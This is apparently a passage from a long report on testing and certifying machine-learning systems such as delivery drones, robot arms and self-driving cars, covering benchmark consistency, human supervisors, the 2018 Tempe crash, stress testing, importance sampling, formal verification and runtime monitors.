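### Consistency in question answering

Newer models score much higher on many tests, but their averages can still hide unreliable answers. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. They had built these from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The exam tests question-answering models, not robots.

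The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit only if a model was right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question. The average for those five models fell to 86%.

The size of this fall depends on how errors are distributed. A model that always failed on the same 3% of questions and always succeeded on the rest would score 97% under either rule. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on every try would answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. The results therefore suggest that many errors were scattered over questions the models usually answered correctly, although some variants may have been harder.

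For a machine, these two patterns call for different tests. Flying a drone through one scene 100 times can expose a mistake it makes there once in 30 flights, but not one it makes every time in a different scene. A single average doesn't show which kind of mistake a machine makes.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. This is only loosely relevant to machines that depend on cameras. A model that misreads a diagram may share no software with a drone's obstacle detector, which also uses a stream of images and perhaps other sensors.

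### What the benchmarks leave open

None of these experiments measures how dangerous an approved product is. The LIBERO models are research systems run in simulation, without the separate safety functions that a commercial robot would normally have. A failure in LIBERO means that the arm did not complete its task, and some failures, such as closing the gripper on empty air, would hurt nobody.

How often the alterations occur also depends on where the robot is used. A camera may almost never move in a factory where a technician bolts it in place and checks it every morning, but it could move every week in a home with children. Converting a 30% success rate with a moved camera into a failure rate in service requires knowing how often the camera moves.

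A manufacturer cannot fairly use a 95% success rate in familiar conditions to claim that its system handles new ones, because several models with such scores did not handle them in benchmarks. The manufacturer may still have a good product, but it needs evidence about the new conditions themselves.

Waymo's record supports a more favourable view of learned software. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in all five areas, despite the variety of traffic. Broad training and careful engineering evidently worked for most situations. The benchmarks and the school-bus case are about the exceptions, and neither shows that such machines are generally less safe than people.

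### When broader training works

The obvious way to fix a weakness is to train the system on the condition where it fails. Fei and colleagues tried this with more than 20,000 demonstrations under varied conditions. Overall success on their altered tasks rose from 68% to about 80%, but the improvement was uneven.

| What the researchers altered | Success before broader training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
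| Camera viewpoint | 56% | 93% |
| Arm's starting position | 22% | 30% |

The camera weakness largely disappeared, at least for the kinds of viewpoint in the test, but the model still failed on most tasks with a new starting position. This may be because a moved camera shows a familiar task from a different angle, while a new starting position requires movements that the demonstrations may not contain. A developer who reported only the overall improvement would have hidden these remaining failures.

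Broader training is more likely to remove a weakness if the new examples separate the right answer from the cues that usually accompany it. For the drone that looks for shadows, this means photographing people in every combination of light and ground. Adding cloudy photographs from a single car park might only teach it a new false cue.

The test after retraining also has to differ from the training. A drone trained and tested only on cables strung at five and ten metres may have learned only those two heights. Success at seven metres would be better evidence, and success at 15 metres with a thinner cable would be better still. Engineers should also repeat the old tests, because adjusting settings to improve performance in one condition affects performance in others. Waymo's August 2025 software release showed that a change meant to improve predictions about traffic in general can make a car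 worse at waiting for a school bus.

Training cannot fix weaknesses that lie outside the learned component. Better recognition of flashing lights would not have corrected a rule that gave too much priority to getting out of a bus's way, and correcting that rule did not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. To know whether they have removed a weakness, developers therefore need to measure how often encounters with the condition lead to the dangerous outcome, whatever the cause.

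## How a human supervisor masks failures and misses them

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote assistant gave the car the wrong answer. More often, a human supervisor prevents harm, but this makes a machine's failure rate harder to interpret. A person who takes control in time during testing prevents a failure, so it is never counted, but the person supervising the machine in service may be slower or busy with another machine.

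Suppose a drone gets into a dangerous situation once every 20 hours and would crash each time if left alone. With no pilot, it would have practically no chance of completing a 360-hour test without a crash. An alert test pilot rescues it 95% of the time, so it crashes once in 400 hours and has a 41% chance of completing the test without a crash. In service, a busier pilot rescues it 80% of the time, so it crashes once in 100 hours. The crash rate has quadrupled, although neither the drone nor its surroundings have changed, because the pilot now misses 20% of dangerous situations instead of 5%.

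### When a takeover counts as a failure

The FAA's criteria for the MK27-2, published in the Federal Register, define failure by outcome and do not list pilot takeovers as failures. If a test pilot sees the drone heading for a crane and steers it around, and the drone then lands where it was supposed to, the flight apparently counts as a success. If the pilot lands it in a nearby field instead, the flight is a failure, even though the drone made the same mistake. The FAA does not allow tests that require exceptional skill or alertness, but an ordinary pilot who is expecting trouble can still hide many of the drone's mistakes.

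From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a test driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), these "disengagement" reports left out testing on private roads, in simulations and in other states, as well as commercial services running under deployment permits.

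The DMV also warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Suppose two companies' cars make the same mistakes, but one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait. The cautious company will report more takeovers and probably have fewer crashes. A company that tests on difficult streets will also look worse than one that tests on easy ones.

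California adopted new rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They drop the disengagement reports. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with serious ones. Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Commenters had asked for this narrower count, partly to reduce the reporting burden.

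The DMV had collected the reports for more than a decade, so its low opinion of them deserves weight. But the narrower count could miss hidden weaknesses, because software that confidently misreads a scene has not necessarily malfunctioned. Some of these cases would appear in another proposed report, which covers sharp braking that cuts a test car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. If a driver noticed the problem early and steered gently around it, the case might not appear in either count.

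### One pilot and 20 drones

A test driver supervises one car, while the pilot of an MK27-2 could have 20 drones, the ratio at which the FAA required Amazon to test. Suppose each drone needs three minutes of help once every ten hours. The pilot then gets two calls an hour and is busy only 10% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But while the pilot is helping one drone for three minutes, or 0.05 hours, any of the other 19 may call:

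probability that another drone calls = 1 − *e*^(−19 × 0.05/10) ≈ 9%

At two calls an hour, this happens about once every five and a half hours. Doubling the fleet would roughly quadruple the number of overlaps, because there would be twice as many calls and twice as many other drones that could interrupt each one. Overlaps fall just as steeply when the drones become more reliable. If each drone needed help once in 1,000 hours, calls would be 100 times rarer and overlaps 10,000 times rarer, about one in six years of continuous flying.

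ALPA, the pilots' union, told the FAA that having 20 drones per pilot would be safe only if the chance of several drones needing the pilot at once were "extremely remote". In FAA guidance for small airplanes, that term describes an event that is not expected in the life of any one airplane but may happen a few times across all airplanes of that type. The FAA did not adopt ALPA's standard and replied that it would base the minimum reliability on the applicant's concept of operations.

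ALPA doubted that the standard was achievable because of interference with satellite navigation and unexpected gusts, which can affect many drones together. The 9% figure assumes that the drones call independently, but if satellite navigation fails over the area, all 20 call at once. Making each drone's parts more reliable would not prevent this. At three minutes each, the last drone waits 57 minutes, much longer than a typical delivery flight. Unless the pilot can send one command to the whole fleet, most of the drones will depend on their automatic safeguards.

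A long test could easily miss such an outage. With 20 drones in the air, 360 hours of flying take only 18 hours by the clock. If an outage occurs on average once every 1,000 clock hours, the test has about a 2% chance of including one, unless the testers stage it.

Researchers also estimate "fan-out", the largest number of drones that one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that the estimate uses how long a drone can operate without attention and how long each interaction takes. In this example, dividing ten hours by three minutes gives 200 drones, which would keep the pilot busy every minute of the shift. This is an upper limit based on average workload, and a pilot would fall behind with far fewer drones whenever calls bunched together.

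### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

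| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never expects her to enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
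| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly in its path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The software had detected the woman early enough, but it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her. Its developers had also not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. If an attentive operator had taken over, the event would have counted as a disengagement under California's old rules, but it is unclear whether it would count as a system failure under the new ones.

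Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limit. By then it could not, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The design relied on the operator to act within seconds, as Boeing's relied on 737 MAX pilots, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began.

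Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

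The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. That is not much time, given that she had taken three seconds to take control after an audible warning earlier in the trip. Someone already watching the road might have been quicker, though, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

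Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it rarely fails. The supervisor may therefore become less reliable as the machine improves. If engineers halve the number of dangerous situations but the supervisor misses twice the share of them, the crash rate stays the same. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

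### Experiments with drone pilots

The most relevant experiment for delivery drones had more encouraging results. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), Adams, Sanchez and colleagues tested six of Wing's pilots in the company's delivery simulator. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and the second with 80 to 100. During each session, crewed aircraft approached the area and the weather turned bad. Workload estimates from wearable sensors stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results disproved the traditional view that supervising more drones makes pilots perform worse.

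The experiment doesn't justify such a strong conclusion, because it had only six pilots and all of them did the session with more drones second, after an hour of practice. The simulated drones also handled their own deliveries, so the pilots mainly decided whether to pause new departures, and they couldn't order a drone to land immediately. The experiment supports the claim that a trained pilot can watch many reliable drones, but it doesn't show how many drones in trouble the same pilot could rescue.

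The accuracy of the pilots' answers to questions about the situation also varied a lot between tasks. In the first session they got about 93% right, but seven of their eight wrong answers were to the two questions that depended on noticing a change in the weather. An update on a text display had reported high winds, and the pilots were supposed to stop departures. Just over two minutes later, four of the six had not done so, and three still had not after another three and a half minutes. In the second session, they got ten of 12 answers to the weather questions right, up from five, which Adams and colleagues attribute to learning. The pilots might have noticed the change sooner at work, because a plain text slide had replaced their usual weather tools, but the experimenters had also told them roughly when to expect an update.

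Sudden changes in the number of drones may also affect a supervisor's accuracy and workload. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changing the number of drones by two or four between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with clips where the number had stayed the same, accuracy was lower after an increase of eight and higher after a decrease of eight. After small reductions, people reported a higher workload than the new number of drones would normally produce.

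These viewers were not pilots, and software can usually report a missing drone on its own. The result is still a reason to test what happens when one pilot suddenly takes over another's fleet, because an experiment with a constant number of drones would not show any such effect. Neither Hunt and colleagues nor Adams and colleagues timed a pilot rescuing a drone, so their experiments don't show what share of dangerous situations a pilot would miss.

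A good flight record can also hide strain on the pilot. *Nighttime human-supervised drone-delivered automated external defibrillators* compared day and night flights of 877 metres over open ground. It found no statistically significant difference in flight performance, but the pilots reported a greater mental workload at night. The flight results alone would not show that the pilots had less attention to spare for an emergency. The paper recommended further tests with GPS loss, unexpected obstacles and tired pilots.

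### What takeovers prevent and reveal

These problems don't justify removing the supervisor, since even the busy pilot in the earlier example prevented four out of five crashes. Companies can also improve supervision. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and installed cameras that alert operators when they look away for several seconds. It also stopped delaying emergency braking and left Volvo's system switched on.

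Takeovers are also some of the best evidence of where a machine is weak, because they are much more common than crashes. Suppose the drone in the example completes its 360-hour test without a crash. Engineers couldn't tell from the crash record where the drone is likely to fail, but the supervisor would have rescued it about 17 times during the test. If 12 of those rescues happened while the drone was climbing out of a backyard, the engineers would know to examine that part of the flight.

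Uber may have had such evidence. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber trained them for these encounters. If the operators sometimes had to take over, those takeovers were evidence of the weakness that later led to someone's death.

The California DMV's criticism applies mainly to annual totals. A single takeover is more informative if the record includes the location, the conditions, what the machine was about to do, and why the person acted. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened without the takeover, much as Volvo did for the Tempe crash, and estimate whether there would have been a collision. The estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy, but it helps distinguish takeovers caused by a pilot's nervousness from those caused by dangerous drone behavior.

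Counting every takeover as a failed test would give manufacturers a reason to tell their test pilots to wait longer before acting, and some of those delays would end in crashes.

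## Methods that search for failures before approval

Engineers can look for a drone's weaknesses before approval, usually in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Pilot takeovers also reveal weaknesses, but only after the drone has got into trouble.

Test flights that imitate ordinary service are used mainly to estimate a failure rate. Even when the estimate is accurate, the flights may include too few crashes to show why the drone crashes. In a search, engineers or an algorithm choose trials that are likely to end in failure, often using the results of earlier ones, and produce a list of conditions in which the drone fails. If a search finds 40 crashes in 1,000 simulated flights, this does not mean that the drone would crash on 4% of ordinary flights, because the simulated flights were chosen for their high risk of failure.

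*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-offs between three ways of checking a system for failures. Formal verification can prove that a failure never occurs in a mathematical model, but it is hard to apply to large and complicated systems. Random sampling works on such systems but can take a very long time to hit a rare failure. Search finds rare failures sooner but generally cannot prove that none remain.

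### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues helped to validate ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft, while the FAA was developing it. When two aircraft are about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X gives the pilots instructions such as "climb" or "do not descend". The researchers wanted to find the rare encounters in which aircraft would still come too close. Their method, adaptive stress testing, has five steps:

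1. Build a simulator and define failure. Theirs contained two aircraft, their sensors, their pilots and the prototype ACAS X software. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
2. Choose the disturbances, which are the things the search may change, and give each a probability. Here they were the pilots' own manoeuvres, with probabilities from a model of US radar data.
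3. Run an encounter and score it.
4. Repeat, mostly choosing disturbances that have led to high scores but sometimes trying new ones. The researchers ran 2,000 repetitions for each starting position.
5. Give engineers the encounter with the highest score.

The score has three parts. An encounter that ends in a near-collision earns a fixed reward. One that ends safely loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed, so close misses score higher than distant ones. Each step also adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which lowers the score more for less likely disturbances.

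The logarithms steer the search toward likely failures. Suppose a drone crashes after one gust of a strength that occurs once in 100 flights, or after three independent gusts that each occur once in ten. The score drops by 4.6 points for the single gust and by 6.9 for the three gusts, so the search reports the single gust, which is ten times as likely. Without this part of the score, the search could fill its list with failures that nobody could prevent, such as Lee and colleagues' example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment.

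The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see, so they let the search choose only the seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random events. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers can replay a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends this method for simulators that are too complicated to control in detail. The method would also let an outside tester search for failures in a drone's software without seeing the manufacturer's code.

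The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, while random sampling found none in the same computing time. The researchers had chosen starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they converged without separating in height. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without anyone describing it in advance, which makes the result a useful check on the method.

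The researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% in large random samples, but it still did worse than TCAS in some situations. One reason was that ACAS X waits longer to alert in order to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

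A drone manufacturer could compare the old and new versions of its software this way before every update. Amazon might have caught the faulty update that shut down two MK30s in December 2024, but only if its simulator had included whatever made the lidar misread the drone's height.

The ACAS X simulator modelled sensors without noise and pilots who always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search therefore could not find near-collisions caused by bad sensor readings or by pilots who ignored instructions. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly toward another aircraft, so it made some failures look more likely than they were.

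### Importance sampling

A search finds failures but gives no rate. Importance sampling recovers the rate by testing hard cases more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to its true probability divided by the probability with which the testers sampled it:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *I*ᵢ × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of simulated flights and *x*ᵢ describes the conditions in flight *i*. *I*ᵢ is 1 if that flight fails and 0 if it doesn't. *P* is the probability of those conditions in service, and *q* is their probability in the test.

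Suppose a drone meets a violent gust between buildings on one flight in 10,000, crashes on a fifth of those flights, and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 50,000. The testers simulate 1,000 flights and put the gust in half of them.

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with the gust | 0.1 on average | 500 |
| Crashes | 0.02 on average | About 100 |
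| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | Almost always zero | 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 1 in 50,000 |

Ordinary sampling would need about five million flights to produce 100 crashes.

A regulator can also use the weights to apply the results to another place. If the gust occurs on one flight in 1,000 in a windier city, each simulated crash gets ten times the weight and the estimate rises to one in 5,000, with no new simulations. But this requires knowing how often the gust occurs, and if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the estimated crash rate.

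The estimate is correct on average only if the testers give some probability to every condition in which the drone can fail. If they never simulate loss of the navigation signal, the estimate omits crashes from that cause. Simulating a condition too rarely also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose signal loss occurs on one flight in 10,000, but the testers sample it only once in 100,000. It will probably not appear in 1,000 simulated flights, so the estimate will be too low. If it does appear and the drone crashes, that crash has a weight of 10 and by itself raises the estimate to one in 100.

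In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to self-driving cars. They trained the surrounding traffic to drive normally most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car. Such training is difficult because dangerous events are rare on the road, so they discarded the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total, and trained only on the rest.

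In the simplest experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million trials in normal traffic and once in 310 trials in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Feng and colleagues then compared how many trials each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
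|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Simulation, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | About 940 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. This made the car's movements realistic, but a model still generated the traffic.

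The weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low when the researchers let the traffic learn from its own increasingly hostile driving, even though the traffic caused more and more crashes. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed style of driving. They could detect the error because they had already measured the crash rate in normal traffic, which would be impractical for a manufacturer with a very reliable drone.

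Their tests varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, which they said others could add by collecting enough data. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same kind of learning to generate test environments that adapt. A learning algorithm gets little guidance when crashes are rare, so *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) gives it a measure of risk throughout the drive.

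### Testing near the boundary

Engineers may also want to know where safe operation ends. They learn little about this from testing under conditions in which a machine almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so it makes sense to concentrate trials on the conditions in between.

Kim (2026), who works for the Seoul company AgentAI, did this in *ROBOGATE* with simulated robot arms that pick up an object and put it down. Kim first ran 10,000 trials with each of two arms, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight and the number of obstacles. For one arm, a Franka Panda, the conditions also included how slippery the object was. The Franka Panda succeeded in 33% of its trials, and Kim then ran 10,000 more with it in the ranges where its success rate had been between 30% and 70%. Further trials with two other arms brought the total to more than 40,000.

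The resulting formula gives the least friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time for an object of a given weight. For a 100-gram object, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.43. For a one-kilogram object, the formula gives about 0.82, although the paper's text says 0.62. An engineer could use a correct boundary to set an operating limit, but would need to add a margin because a robot that fails half the time is not acceptable.

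The extra trials improved Kim's prediction of failures only slightly. The probability that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success rose from 0.754 to 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kim credits the focus on the boundary, but the second stage also doubled the number of Franka trials. The paper reports 0.754 for both 10,000 and 20,000 evenly spread trials, so it is unclear whether Kim ran the larger comparison separately. The improvement may have come partly from having more data.

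Boundary-focused testing can also steer trials away from a hidden weakness. Kim divided the range of each condition into ten parts and averaged the success rate within each part. Suppose testers did the same for a drone that fails on half of its flights in low sun over wet ground, where low sun and wet ground each make up one part in ten. Only a tenth of the low-sun flights are over wet ground, so their average success rate is 95%, and the same is true of the wet-ground flights. Both averages are well outside the 30–70% range, so the second stage would not concentrate on either condition. The first stage would still produce about 50 of these failures in 10,000 flights, and an engineer who examined them one by one could find the pattern.

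### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Suppose a drone's simple controller computes max(0, 10 − *d*), where *d* is the distance to an obstacle in metres, and brakes if the result is above 3. For every distance from 2 to 6 metres, the result is between 4 and 8, so the drone always brakes. Testing could check only some of these distances, because there are infinitely many. The proof fails if the range extends to 8 metres, where the result is 2 and the drone does not brake.

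ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers built a prototype from 45 small neural networks, each with 300 units that perform this kind of calculation. Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Once every unit is fixed as zero or active, the rest is simple arithmetic, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University built a solver called Reluplex that eliminates most combinations without examining them one at a time. They proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching fast, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed.

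For ordinary code, the main obstacle to formal proof has been time, since a proof could take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length as 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them all, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected AI to be well suited to the task because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again.

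The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude used proofs to check whether any input could crash them. While working on the proofs, it found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed over years of testing, according to the Russian-language site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

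According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. A drone that uses the same library on another type of processor would need a new proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more widely used. Like Anthropic's proofs, this one covers the compiled program instead of the source code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

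A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Anthropic and Theorem proved that the programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program that reports a drone's height in feet to a controller that expects metres could meet all these conditions. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such errors, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Rushby's finding about wrong requirements in flight software supports their argument.

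### Why a proof about code does not cover what the camera sees

The ACAS Xu proofs were possible partly because the inputs have clear meanings, so engineers can write "another aircraft is 500 metres ahead" as a range of numbers. Nobody has a formula that picks out all the images containing a person, so engineers cannot define "a person is below the drone" in the same way, or state the property they would like to prove about that situation.

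They can prove something narrower, for example that the network gives the same answer for a particular photograph under any brightness change up to a small limit. This rules out some errors, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, and it covers only images close to that photograph. The network described earlier that finds people by their shadows might meet this standard for every sunny photograph in the collection and still miss everyone on an overcast day.

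Size is another obstacle. A network that reads a one-megapixel colour image takes three million numbers as input, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network. Image networks are usually much larger too.

Proofs are still useful for the software that acts on camera data, as long as engineers remember that the proofs assume the data is correct. In the Pendleton shutdowns of December 2024, a proof that the motors stop only when the software registers a landing would have been valid, but both drones would still have fallen. Safety required the motors to stop only when the drone was on the ground. Proving that requires assumptions about the size of the height sensor's errors, and rain, dust or an update can make those assumptions false.

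### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the conditions it covered. A drone that never fails in the conditions that make up 99.9% of its flights, but fails on half of the rest, still fails about once in 2,000 flights.

Even within the conditions covered, a search that finds no failures proves less than a formal proof. Lee and colleagues note that if their algorithm returns an encounter without a near-collision, either none was possible from that starting position or the algorithm failed to find it. Engineers can measure how good a search is by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. If it misses five of 20, finding nothing else is only weak evidence that the software is safe. A high score is less informative than a low one, because the faults engineers think of planting may be easier to find than the ones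 they overlooked.

The simulator may also be wrong. Kim further trained NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO, the household benchmark described earlier. The model succeeded in 97.65% of trials in LIBERO's simulator but in none of 68 scenarios in ROBOGATE's simulator. A conventional program completed all 68, so the tasks were possible. Kim concludes that benchmark scores do not predict whether a robot is ready for industrial use.

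But the objects, scene layouts and cameras changed along with the simulator, and GR00T had learned from two camera views while ROBOGATE apparently supplied one. All six other models Kim tested also scored zero, even in standard lighting, which could mean that the models are fragile or that the test setup did not suit them. Kim had not yet compared the results with a real arm, so the experiment doesn't show which simulator is closer to reality, but it does show that a regulator who received only one of the two scores could be badly misled.

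Real flights are the obvious check. In *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, Bolck, Merkli and colleagues (2026) argue that drones with AI need dedicated test sites that produce evidence under realistic and dangerous conditions, and present their own site in Switzerland as an example. Testers could also follow Feng and colleagues and fly a real drone among virtual obstacles. For overhead cables, this would work only if the drone's cameras had to detect the virtual cable. If testers gave the cable's position to the flight software, they would skip the step the drone is most likely to get wrong.

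Simulator errors are less harmful when the search finds a failure than when it finds none. If a simulated drone hits a cable while climbing out of a backyard, testers can string up a real cable and check in an afternoon whether the danger is real. But when the simulator draws cables too thick, the simulated drone avoids them all, and testers have no reason to repeat the flight with a real cable.

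## Limiting the harm of failures nobody found

A drone can enter service with a weakness that every search missed. Besides relying on a human supervisor, engineers can limit the harm by letting a second system take over, or by planning flights so that a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance uses three parts, in an arrangement engineers call the Simplex design. A complex controller flies the drone in ordinary conditions and may contain learned components that nobody can fully verify. A fallback controller can do very little, but engineers have checked it thoroughly. A runtime monitor hands control to the fallback before the drone crosses a safety limit. The industry standard ASTM F3269 covers this kind of monitoring. *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, by Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center,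 describes it as a way to contain "otherwise unsafe systems".

Suppose a delivery drone may fly only in a corridor between two rows of houses. A learned planner chooses its path. The fallback can only brake, hover and return to the middle of the corridor. The monitor has to switch while the drone still has room to stop:

switching distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here *v* is the speed toward the edge, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *e* the largest expected position error. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared and an error of 5 metres, the monitor must switch 33.5 metres from the edge when the speed is 15 metres per second, and 9.5 metres from it when the speed is 5.

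If the planner misclassifies a reflection in a window as open sky and turns the drone toward the houses at 15 metres per second, the monitor switches to the fallback in time and the drone stops inside the corridor, even though nobody had considered reflections. This is the method's great advantage against hidden weaknesses. But the fallback also depends on assumptions, including how quickly the drone can brake. If a tailwind cuts the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 15 metres more than the monitor allowed.

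In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a very small program stops it when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They proved that whenever this program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved, in a model of the switching software, that a stop request replaces every movement command with zero speed.

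The proofs were feasible because the programs are small, but they leave out the lidar readings the program depends on. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline, and a robot moving at one metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. In laboratory tests with moved obstacles, the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software. A monitor's interventions, like a pilot's takeovers, help show where the main controller is weak.

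### When the monitor shares a sensor

If the main controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of these failures, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours remains. This assumes that the monitor catches failures from every cause equally well.

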